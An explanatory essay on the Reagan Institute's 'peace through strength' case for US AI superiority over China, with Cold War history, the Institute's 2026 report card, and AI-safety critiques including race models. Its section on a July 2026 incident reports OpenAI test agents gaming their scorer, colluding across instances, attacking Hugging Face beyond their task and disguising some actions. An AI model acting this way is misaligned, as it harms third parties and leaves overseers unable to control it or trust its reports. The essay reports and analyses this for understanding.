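# The Reagan Institute's peace-through-strength view of AI competition with China, and its critics

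## The Reagan Institute and the idea of peace through strength

The Ronald Reagan Institute is a policy institute in Washington, D.C., named after the American president of 1981 to 1989. It wants the United States to stay militarily and economically ahead of China, and it treats artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a field in which the country must keep that lead. Its guiding idea is Reagan's doctrine of "peace through strength", which holds that superior military power prevents war by deterring rivals. Many people who work on AI safety and arms control think applying this doctrine to AI makes disaster more likely. Few of them name the Institute, and most of their criticism is aimed at a wider view that it shares with much of Washington. The dispute is older than AI, and much of it is about whether Reagan's military buildup in the 1980s won the Cold War or merely coincided with its end.

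### The Institute

The Institute is the Washington arm of the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation, which runs the Reagan Library in Simi Valley, California. According to the Reagan Foundation's *New Reagan Institute Survey*, the Foundation is nonpartisan and is the only nonprofit that Reagan himself created to advance his legacy. It opened the Washington office in 2018, and The Washington Times (2018) noted that no other presidential foundation had a formal presence in the capital. The Reagan Institute says its job is to actively promote Reagan's principles as well as preserve his legacy. This mission leaves it less free than an ordinary think tank to revise its view of a president, which matters when its director writes the history of Reagan's greatest success.

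The Reagan Institute's Center for Peace Through Strength handles its defense work. According to the Institute's *Centers, Programs & Policy Work*, the center starts from Reagan's view that nothing deters aggressors or protects peace better than a strong American military. Roger Zakheim has directed the Institute since it opened. The Reagan Foundation's *Roger Zakheim* lists his earlier posts as general counsel of the House Armed Services Committee and as a deputy assistant secretary of defense. In between, he led a law firm's government affairs practice. Rachel Hoff, the policy director, leads the Center for Peace Through Strength and a second center on freedom and democracy. She used to write speeches for Senator John McCain, according to *Rachel Hoff*, a profile from the think tank CNAS.

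The Institute publishes a yearly report card on what it calls the National Security Innovation Base, meaning the agencies, laboratories, universities, firms, investors and allies that produce technology for US security. It has also run a national defense poll since 2018. The Reagan Institute's Strategy Group, made up of experienced conservative foreign policy specialists, meets each summer and produces a volume of essays, the seventh in 2026. The group believes that American leadership, including military strength, is the best guarantee of peace, but its members interpret the Cold War differently. The sixth volume includes David Feith's "A New Cold War in an Age of Doubt" and Heino Klinck's "The Cold War Paradigm is Inadequate for U.S.-China Strategic Competition".

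The best-known product is the Reagan National Defense Forum, a December gathering at the Library of cabinet officials, members of Congress, generals, foreign dignitaries and company executives. The Reagan Foundation's *Reagan National Defense Forum* lists eleven forum themes from 2013 to 2024, ten of which contain the words "peace through strength". Kim (2026), in *Reagan National Defense Forum*, reported that the forum of 4–5 December 2026 drew over 700 people. Its theme was "Rebuilding Strength, Restoring Peace", and the Reagan Foundation's *Keynote Address by President Donald J. Trump* (2026) billed the opening speech as the first by a sitting president in the forum's thirteen meetings.

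Donald Trump spent much of that speech defending his war with Iran. "I was right," he told the audience, according to ABC News' *Trump uses Reagan Library speech to defend a foreign policy* (2026). KSL's *Trump will bring his brand of 'peace through strength'* described the forum beforehand as a chance to press Republicans for $1.5 trillion in military spending before Democrats took over Congress in January. The Institute's director already supported the request. In *President Trump's Golden Defense Opportunity*, Zakheim and Stanton called it potentially the largest peacetime increase in history, bigger than Reagan's, and praised Trump for having used American force "to restore deterrence". As the Institute uses the phrase, "peace through strength" means that a president may sometimes have to fight to keep the threat of force believable, and an outsider may fairly ask how much fighting is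 compatible with "peace".

### How strength is supposed to produce peace

The doctrine begins with capability, which means forces strong enough that a rival that attacked would probably fail, or would suffer heavy losses even if it succeeded. These forces will not deter a rival that thinks the state will not use them, so the state also needs credibility, a reputation for meaning what it threatens. Sustaining budgets over many years, stating plainly what it will defend, and having allies all help build that reputation. Zakheim said on Fox News Radio's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) that peace through strength requires working closely with allies.

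Capability and credibility together are meant to deter an attack by making the attacker's expected loss exceed its expected gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival values a piece of territory at 10 and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking it. It also sees a 50 percent chance that the defender will fight back, which would mean a loss of 8. Its expected gain is 5 and its expected loss is 4, so it attacks. The defender could increase its capability by buying better weapons, reducing the rival's estimated chance of success to 30 percent and its expected gain to 3. Or it could increase its credibility by convincing the rival that there is a 90 percent chance it will fight back, raising the expected loss to 7.2. Either change would prevent the attack. All of these numbers are the rival's estimates, and many of the ways deterrence can fail involve errors in them.

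Reagan's version added the step of negotiating from advantage. A rival that cannot win an arms race has a reason to trade weapons away while it still has something to trade. The Claremont Review of Books calls this "arm to negotiate" and cites an April 1982 National Security Council meeting where Reagan argued that rearming would strengthen his position with Soviet negotiators. "The Soviets do not believe they can keep up with us," he said. Admirers say Reagan built up in order to build down, a phrase used in The American Spectator's *Blessed Are the Well-Armed Peacemakers*.

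This account implies two different goals, to keep the rival from attacking and to defeat it. A rival can accept the first. Reagan expressed the second when he told his adviser Richard Allen, "My theory of the Cold War is we win and they lose," a line that *When Reagan Rearmed America* (Judge, 2026) repeats. A government that hears its opponent wants to defeat it has much more to fear than one that hears only of deterrence, even if the tanks and missiles facing it are the same.

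### The security dilemma

The standard explanation of how peace through strength can fail is what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. One state's defensive buildup makes a rival feel less safe, so the rival arms in turn, even if neither wants a war. Suppose State A buys missiles to protect itself. State B can see the missiles but not A's intentions, so it plans for the worst and buys its own. A takes B's purchase as proof that it was right to worry. After a few rounds, both have spent a great deal, are less safe than when they started, and have less time to decide whether a radar signal is an attack.

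The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether an observer can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It is worst when attacking is easier and the weapons can't be told apart, and mild when defending is easier and they can.

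The two theories lead to opposite policies. If the rival is an opportunist, restraint invites an attack and a buildup prevents one. But if the rival is frightened, a buildup increases its fear and restraint calms it. Supporters of Reagan's policy think the 1970s showed that the Soviet Union was an opportunist. His predecessor, Jimmy Carter, had blocked the B-1 bomber and new nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, as Judge recounts, yet by the time Reagan took office the Soviet Union had deployed new SS-20 missiles against Europe and sent an army into Afghanistan. That is decent evidence that one side's restraint is not enough to make the other side show restraint. It is much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders felt no fear, since a government can be both opportunistic and afraid.

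### Who won the Cold War

Roger Zakheim, the Reagan Institute's director, makes the historical case for this idea in his book *Peace Through Strength: How Reagan's Military Buildup Won the Cold War*. It came out on 17 November 2026, according to the Reagan Foundation's *Conversation and Book Signing with Reagan Institute Director Roger Zakheim*, although the Foundation's shop had earlier advertised 3 November. According to the shop's summary, *Peace Through Strength*, Zakheim argues that steady military investment, confident allies and "strategic clarity" changed Soviet behavior and helped defeat the Soviet Union without a shot. The summary also presents the buildup as a lesson for restoring deterrence in "today's era of renewed great-power competition".

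Ted Galen Carpenter, who reviewed the book in Reason's *How was the Cold War won?* (2026), criticizes Zakheim directly. He likes the account of the budget fight inside the administration, where Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger beat the budget director, David Stockman, because Reagan put the buildup ahead of every other goal. But he does not accept the book's explanation of what caused the Soviet Union to change course. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in Moscow in 1985, brought a fairly young team that already wanted economic reform, a more open society and a less confrontational foreign policy. The failures of the Soviet economy had become nearly impossible to ignore. Carpenter grants that the buildup "undoubtedly played a role" but thinks Moscow would probably not have changed course without this change of ideas. He adds that if an old-style Soviet leadership had felt cornered, the same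 buildup might have set off a crisis like the ones over Berlin and Cuba, which is a historical version of the security dilemma.

How much Zakheim and Carpenter disagree depends on the version of Zakheim's thesis. The Hoover Institution's *Winning The Long Game* (2026), which introduces an interview with Zakheim, says the buildup hastened the end of a Soviet Union "already struggling with an anemic economy" and aged leaders. Carpenter could accept most of that. The stronger version, that American arms were a major cause of Gorbachev's rise and then of the Soviet collapse, requires evidence about why a small group of men in Moscow chose him, and such evidence is hard to find in the Pentagon's files.

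William Inboden, a historian who has also written for the Institute's Strategy Group, makes a related and more careful case in *The Peacemaker* (2022). He thinks Reagan both pressured and courted the Soviets from the start, and drove them into an arms race they could neither afford nor win. The result was what Inboden calls a "negotiated surrender". In *A Roundtable on William Inboden, The Peacemaker* (McCormick, Donaghy and colleagues, 2023), historians discussing the book with him praised the research but split over the thesis. Aaron Donaghy disputes the evidence that Reagan combined the two approaches early on. Inboden points to Reagan lifting a grain embargo in 1981 and sending a handwritten letter to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Donaghy replies that senators from farm states forced the embargo decision, and that a second, hostile letter went out with the friendly one. Washington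 also closed its private channel to the Soviet ambassador and sent no ambassador of its own to Moscow for nearly a year.

Donaghy instead sees a change of course during 1983, when the hardliners lost ground and Secretary of State George Shultz took charge of Soviet policy. From 1984, Reagan looked for agreements. John Sbardellati, another of the reviewers, thinks Reagan improvised more than he followed a single plan, and Andrew Hunt says many of the causes lay inside the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Inboden answers that a grand strategy has to adapt and that quarrels among advisers do not disprove one. He is partly right, but if any change of course can count as adaptation, it becomes hard to test whether there was a strategy. Donaghy also warns against the opposite error of treating the Soviet collapse as inevitable, since nobody in January 1981 could safely have predicted it.

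Other historians go further. James Graham Wilson's *The Triumph of Improvisation* (2014) credits the end of the Cold War to individuals who adapted to events, Gorbachev above all. Max Boot, a biographer of Reagan and once a committed hawk, argued in *Reagan Didn't Win the Cold War* (2024) that Gorbachev's choices brought down the Soviet system and that the myth of Reagan's victory misleads Republicans about China. Boot criticizes the wider Republican view rather than the Institute.

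If these historians are right, superior force worked, to the extent it did, because the Soviet leader happened to be a reformer, so the policy depends on luck as well as money. Carpenter adds that the Soviet Union was a military power with a wretched economy. China has the world's second-largest economy, so trying to exhaust it by outspending it would be much less likely to succeed.

### Reagan's arms control record

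Both camps cite Reagan's dealings over nuclear weapons in their support, partly because he wanted more missiles but loathed the prospect of using them. In *Making the Unipolar Moment*, Brands quotes him saying in 1978 that "Our goal is a stable peace", and in 1980 objecting to a nuclear doctrine that held tens of millions of people hostage.

In November 1983 NATO ran an exercise called Able Archer, which rehearsed the steps toward releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials apparently feared that it was cover for a real attack, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. How close this came to war is still unclear. Donaghy notes in the roundtable by McCormick and colleagues that the most important Soviet documents remain closed, and the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the war scare is largely a myth. Reagan's reaction is much better documented. He wrote in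 his diary that month that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended one. Two years into the buildup, he had recognized the security dilemma on his own. Critics take the episode as proof that the buildup nearly caused the war it was meant to prevent. Admirers can answer that no war came and that Reagan's new forces put him in a position to reassure the Soviets.

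At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons within a decade. The talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which Gorbachev wanted to confine to the laboratory. Doves remember how much Reagan was ready to give up, while hawks remember that he refused Gorbachev's condition. A column in The Washington Times (2025) lists the walkout among the acts by which Reagan took on the Soviet empire. The dispute is also a clear example of the problem Jervis described. Reagan thought of a missile shield as purely defensive and even offered to share the technology, but to a Soviet planner, a country with a working shield could strike first and survive the retaliation.

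The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, is the best evidence for negotiating from advantage. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, the Soviets more than twice as many as the Americans, and each let the other's inspectors verify the process. Reagan had proposed this "zero option" in 1981, when the Soviet Union had deployed its SS-20 missiles and the United States had nothing comparable in Europe to give up. American Pershing II and cruise missiles began arriving there in late 1983, and it is hard to see why Moscow would have agreed to the trade without them.

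But in 1983 the Soviet leadership responded to the same missiles by walking out of the talks. The treaty became possible only in early 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that it be tied to limits on missile defense. A review of Inboden's book in The New Republic concludes that Reagan's pursuit of peace mattered more than his toughness. The INF case fits a more complicated account, in which the missiles gave Reagan something to trade but remained in Europe for more than three years before Moscow had a leader who wanted to trade for them.

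## The Institute's case for American superiority in AI

The Reagan Institute argues that AI adds to a country's economic and military power, and that China intends to lead the field and is catching up. In its view, the United States is good at inventing the technology but slow to get it to its forces. It concludes that Washington should buy faster, spend more and work more closely with private companies.

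The Institute's argument depends mostly on the third claim. Deterrence depends on what a rival expects to happen in a war, and a model in a California data center hardly affects that until the military uses it in drones, ships or planning. If both countries can get models of roughly equal quality, the country that uses them better has the advantage. The Institute therefore only needs to show that a research lead will not turn into military strength by itself, not that America is losing in research.

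### How AI adds to national power

The law professor Matthew Waxman gives the most careful version of the first claim in *AI and National Security*, an essay for the Institute from about 2023. He uses the defense analyst Paul Scharre's list of four ingredients of national strength in AI: computing hardware (especially advanced chips), the right data, human talent, and institutions that can apply and adapt the technology. Waxman thought the United States had an edge in chips and talent, though that edge "may prove fleeting". He thought the United States and China each had their own advantages in data, and that both were working hard on their institutions.

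AI can raise productivity across the economy, but it will also displace workers. In war, it can guide weapons, plan logistics, identify targets, analyze intelligence and speed up decisions at every level of command. Waxman adds that AI is also a source of political power. The United States has to protect open debate from AI-generated disinformation, while China wants better surveillance and censorship at home and exports the tools.

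He is more cautious than the slogan of superiority. People could rarely tell early on how a revolutionary technology would change national power, or which states would use it best. He writes that as military AI spreads, it will matter who masters the concepts for using and countering it, as well as who develops it faster. That supports the Institute's emphasis on putting AI to use, but also gives reason to doubt confident forecasts about who will gain.

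### The 2026 report card

The evidence on slow adoption comes mainly from the Institute's yearly report card on the National Security Innovation Base. The Reagan Institute (2026) published the fourth edition on 11 March. The consulting firm McKinsey supplied the facts, and the advisory board included executives whose companies could benefit from the spending the report card recommends.

The Reagan Institute's *NSIB Report Card* grades ten indicators. The Institute judges each on two or three criteria, using statistics and interviews with current and former leaders in government and business. An A means performance that is the best in the world and lives up to American potential. A C means weaknesses with a flat or falling trend, a D means major weaknesses that significantly undermine the system, and an F means a catastrophic weakness. The standard can be American potential, other countries'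 performance or both, and a year without progress can lower a grade. The Institute calls the grades "holistic" and gives no formula, so readers cannot recalculate a grade even though they can check the facts behind it.

| Indicator | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense modernization | Turning inventions into military equipment at speed and scale | D | D |
| Innovation leadership | Quality of US research and commercialization | A- | B+ |
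| Pull-through for broader national priorities | Benefits to the wider economy and government | B | B |
| Customer clarity | How clearly the government signals and funds what it wants | D+ | B- |
| Innovation capital | Public and private money and infrastructure | B+ | B+ |
| Private sector innovator base | Startups, established contractors and large technology firms | B+ | A- |
| Public and civil innovation base | Government laboratories and universities | C | C- |
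| Manufacturing capacity and industrial base | Ability to produce what the military needs | D | D+ |
| International alliances and partnerships | Technology links with allies | C | C- |
| Talent base | Domestic and foreign-born skilled workers | C- | D+ |

The grade for customer clarity, which reflects the government's intentions, rose more sharply than any other in 2026. The Pentagon announced an overhaul of its buying rules, cut its list of critical technologies from fourteen to six and made AI an explicit priority. Congress added $150 billion to the regular defense budget. But the grade for defense modernization, which reflects delivered equipment, stayed at D. The average time to deliver a major program's first capability rose to nearly twelve years. At the front in Ukraine, American drones were effective about 10 percent of the time, against 90 percent for Ukrainian drones, though the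 American ones cost 16 to 160 times as much. Supporters can fairly reply that new buying rules take years to produce weapons, but that also means the 2026 grades cannot yet show that the new rules work.

The A- for private innovators also calls for caution. Pentagon commitments to the top fifteen defense technology companies grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2023 to $4.3 billion in 2025, still under 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars. SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril received 84 percent of that money. The Institute also counts investor confidence, noting that these three companies are together worth more than the largest traditional contractors combined. But their market value is weak evidence of military strength, because it reflects what investors expect the companies to earn, and SpaceX has a large civilian business.

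Most of the Institute's seven recommendations would help companies sell to the government or expand production. The first is to make more advance market commitments, in which the government promises years ahead to buy a product that meets its requirements, so that investors will pay for a factory to make it. Others include faster arms exports to allies, paid apprenticeships and shared buildings for classified work.

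The one recommendation devoted to AI concerns "edge AI", which runs directly on a drone, vehicle or soldier's device. If a drone relies on a model in a distant data center to identify vehicles in its video, it loses that ability when an enemy jams the connection. A smaller model on board could keep working. The Institute thinks the Pentagon has invested too heavily in AI for places with good connections, and the facts it cites support this. The most visible rollout so far, GenAI.mil, gives more than three million personnel access to chatbots for unclassified work.

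### How close is China?

The Institute lowered its grade for innovation leadership from A- to B+, partly because China is catching up in AI. It cites 40 notable American AI models, compared with 15 Chinese and 3 European ones, and a performance gap of 1.7 percent between American and Chinese models, down from 9.3 percent a year earlier. These figures come from Stanford University's AI Index of April 2025, which was nearly a year old when the report card came out. The American and Chinese model counts are for 2024, according to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai.

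Newer figures support part of the Institute's claim. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, so China's total rose from less than two-fifths of the American total to three-fifths in a year. But the performance gap did not shrink further. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put it at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and reported that the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025.

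That percentage is less informative than it looks because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464. By the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave the votes unchanged but cut the gap to 1.6 percent.

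The research group Epoch AI instead merges many benchmarks into one index and measures the gap between American and Chinese models in months. By its count, American developers made every model at the frontier from 2023 to about January 2026. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. This contradicts the view that the two countries are trading first place, probably because Arena voters mostly judge everyday answers while many of Epoch's benchmarks test harder skills. Neither Arena nor Epoch's index measures how a model would perform in a war, but the harder tests seem closer to what the Institute cares about.

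It is hard to tell whether the gap kept closing during 2026. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, but the gap between open and closed models is not the same as the gap between China and the United States. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that on 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot had reason to publish tests that favored its model, so K3 probably had not caught up with Claude Fable 5, and American labs have released stronger models since. China appears to be behind by months rather than years.

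A count of models cannot establish even that much. Stanford counted 61 notable American models in 2023 and 40 in 2024, according to Fudan's summary, while the Chinese count stayed at 15. The American lead in the count shrank by almost half, but that doesn't mean American AI got worse. A count gives a minor release the same weight as a breakthrough, and it leaves out computing power, price, and how many people and armed forces use the models.

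China may be doing better on use than the count suggests. The Institute cites a survey in which 60 percent of Chinese employees used AI every week, against 37 percent of Americans. Ngor Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the congressional commission that studies China's economy and security, describes a feedback loop. Most Chinese labs publish their models and charge far less than foreign competitors, so more people adopt the models, which helps the labs improve them. Developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, more than for any other model family.

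The best evidence for the Institute's case is that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, while the Pentagon takes nearly twelve years, about twenty times as long, to deliver a major program. The comparison exaggerates the delay for AI, since software can reach soldiers much faster than a new bomber can. Even so, a country that promptly adopted slightly worse models could easily end up with the stronger military.

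### Chip export controls

The United States has also tried to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips. Waxman thought around 2023 that the controls were already hurting Chinese AI development. But he saw that tighter controls give China more reason to make its own chips and cause friction with allies whose help is needed. Dale Swartz, a McKinsey partner who advises on the report card, is more doubtful in *On Inconvenient Truths and Strategic Distance*, written for the Institute's Strategy Group around late 2024. He thinks China has become a real innovator, which makes containing its technology difficult and perhaps impossible. He calls the gains from the chip bans "likely temporary" because Beijing is investing heavily in advanced chips and American firms are losing sales.

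Chinese labs have far less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on it in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Export controls are only part of the reason, because American companies also have much more money. The Next Web puts private AI investment in the United States at 23 times China's. If Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier despite this, the controls are probably delaying them more than stopping them, which is still useful, but only if the US government makes use of the extra time.

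The report card shows how unsettled American policy is. The Institute lists as a strength that American hardware powers more than 90 percent of Chinese language models. This gives Washington leverage, but it also means that American chips are helping China close the gap with the United States, which lost its A- because that gap had narrowed. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a firm already on its lists. That November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China.

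### How much superiority, and at what cost

The Institute's contributors disagree about how far the United States can or should go. Waxman asks whether the American system is better placed than China's to compete in AI, and whether it can do what competition requires without eroding its own virtues. He answers both with a qualified "probably".

That answer depends on how well Washington handles five tasks. It needs to regulate AI enough to earn public trust without stifling experimentation. Waxman did not yet see it as a bad thing that the United States was slower to regulate than China and the European Union. Washington also needs some industrial policy, such as subsidies and research funding, while accepting that China will "always out-plan it". It has to secure its supply chains, train more people and attract more from abroad, and get the military to adopt AI, which Waxman considered as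 much a matter of organization and culture as of technology.

The worry about virtues comes from the political scientist Aaron Friedberg. He argued that Americans' distrust of government kept the state from growing too powerful during the Cold War, and so protected the inventiveness that helped the country compete. Waxman adopts this lesson but warns that Cold War comparisons "can be misleading or dangerous".

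Swartz shares the concern, asking whether Washington can use tools such as industrial policy without imitating China. He proposes "strategic distance", an idea from business. A government would assess its military, economic, technological and ideological strength, then build a sufficient lead in each through leaps in capability rather than matching China's moves one by one. He wants defense spending of about 5 percent of GDP, but he thinks the military distance is still shrinking, so "overmatch may be impossible" and even parity could be hard to keep. The report card's introduction, by contrast, says the country "has everything it needs" to secure its superiority. If Swartz is right, the Institute may have to defend a balance of power it would once have called a failure.

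In *A New Cold War in an Age of Doubt*, from about mid-2025, David Feith accepts the Cold War comparison that worries Waxman but thinks America's position is worse this time. The United States began the first Cold War as the leading industrial power and remained so. Now China has 2.5 times America's electricity-generating capacity, up from about a third in 1999. Feith thinks this edge "alone could prove decisive" in deploying AI, which needs a great deal of power. That is plausible, although the capacity helps AI only where data centers can connect to it and obtain chips.

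Because Americans doubt themselves and no single shock has united them, Feith recommends modest goals, such as deterring a war over Taiwan and keeping China from dominating strategic industries. He also wants measurable targets, such as that 30 percent of the most advanced logic chips be made in the United States by 2030, rather than the projected 20 percent. None of his targets concerns AI models. He compares current defense spending, about 3 percent of GDP, with a Cold War average of 7.5 percent. The report card instead gives the Cold War figure as 9 to 11 percent, which is more typical of the 1950s and 1960s and makes today's budget look smaller than a fair comparison would.

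Feith is also less worried than Waxman about drawing private institutions into the competition with China. He admires the technologists who found companies "explicitly in the national interest" and wants similar efforts in universities, finance and the media. These efforts would be voluntary, but Waxman counts dispersed power among America's advantages over China, and power would be less dispersed if the country's newspapers and banks all served one national strategy.

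The Institute linked AI to deterrence at its 2025 defense forum. The Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025) lists a panel on "Advancing AI for Competitive Advantage Over China" with the chief executives of C3 AI and Booz Allen, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the admiral in charge of American forces in the Indo-Pacific. The panel was well suited to discussing how to get AI into the military quickly, but it had no specialist in arms control or AI safety to ask how China might respond or whether the systems would do what commanders wanted.

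### What the report card does not measure

The report card also does not discuss AI safety or loss of control, meaning that advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions and cannot be corrected. It uses "alignment", which in AI research means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, only when discussing matters such as research priorities and the Pentagon's organization. It uses "existential risk" to describe the threat to production and innovation from a shortage of skilled workers and new limits on recruiting them abroad.

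The Institute designed the report card to assess an industrial system, so some of this is unsurprising. It has also published Waxman's essay, which takes regulation and social harms seriously but does not discuss loss of control either. But the choice of measures affects the advice. If the Pentagon fielded unreliable AI twice as fast, its modernization grade could rise, and no indicator is designed to detect the unreliability. This matters most for the recommendation on edge AI, because the jamming that makes an onboard model useful can also stop a human operator from correcting it.

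## The case from AI safety and arms control

The Reagan Institute worries that China will get ahead. AI safety researchers add the danger that developers could lose the ability to correct their own systems, which would harm even the country that wins the race. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because such a system might foresee and block attempts to shut it down.

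A lead in AI gained by skipping tests may be worth less than a lead in missiles, because a country can leave its missiles in their silos, but an untested AI system may harm the country that built it. The writers below mostly criticize the wider idea of an AI race with China, not the Institute by name.

### How a race makes developers less careful

The standard model of the problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

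A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *µ*. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the cut also makes its own victory more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity reduces that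 chance to zero, but with five teams at the lower enmity it is 60 percent.

Disaster becomes more likely when the two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, with the formulas giving a 67 percent chance. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, which is just cautious enough that the follower has no reason to take the risk of trying to overtake it. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions.

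This result supports the hawks' belief that a large American lead is safer than a near tie. It also helps their critics, because halving the enmity makes the leader as cautious as doubling its lead would. If a buildup widens the lead but also frightens the rival, as the security dilemma predicts, the added fear cancels some of the benefit.

In the model, teams make calculated decisions without emotion. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar game that people played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Their taste for risk did not fully explain their choices. Early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind also pushed them toward the unsafe option. Unsafe development endangered only the player who chose it, so the experiment leaves out the shared danger that makes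 an AI race worrying.

The economist Li Gan includes that danger in a model of three competing AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The companies start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and work toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months in the model, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each may devote to making AI more capable, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 percent.

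The model takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. The comparison between policies is more useful. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54 percent, and one lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule covering all labs. But delay helps in the model because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. If they learned nothing, slowing down could increase the danger by prolonging it.

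### A worked example

An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a country faces a cautious rival. If the country is cautious too, it has a 50 percent chance of finishing first, and there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe whoever wins. If it races, the figures are 70 percent and 20 percent. It values winning at 1, catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe win at *v*, which is 1 − *e* in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The expected values are:

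- Caution: 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) = 0.475 + 0.475*v*
- Racing: 0.80 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) = 0.56 + 0.24*v*

Racing is better for the country only if it values a safe win by its rival at less than about 36% of its own (*v* < 0.085/0.235 ≈ 0.36). Changing one input at a time moves this threshold a lot.

| Change to the invented inputs | Racing is better if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.36 |
| Caution gives only a 30% chance of finishing first | 0.65 |
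| Racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe | 0.76 |
| Racing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe | Never better |
| The rival responds by racing, so the chance of finishing first stays at 50% | Never better |

A supporter of the race would put *v* close to zero, because the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced AI to dominate other countries and entrench its rule at home. They would also expect caution to set the country back further, and good engineers to keep the added risk small. A safety researcher would argue that the risk from racing is higher than 20 percent. If it is above about 32 percent, racing is the worse choice even for a country that thinks a Chinese victory is as bad as catastrophe.

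In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across most tasks, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. A country that provokes its rival into racing faces more danger without improving its odds of winning. This argument fails if the rival would have raced anyway, and people who study China disagree about whether it is racing for superintelligence.

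### The July 2026 incident

Nobody can measure the chance that a future superintelligence escapes control, but there is now evidence about weaker systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

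OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognized that this was outside their assignment and did it anyway. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents disguised what they were doing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) said OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

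This falls well short of the catastrophe that safety researchers fear. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the attack wound down as their runs ended. Still, agents at a leading AI company cooperated against their instructions and hid some of that cooperation. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will fix this. A hawk can answer that engineers learn from failures and that a lead over China gives them time to do so, which is a fair reply if the company uses the time that way.

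### Alternatives to an unrestricted race

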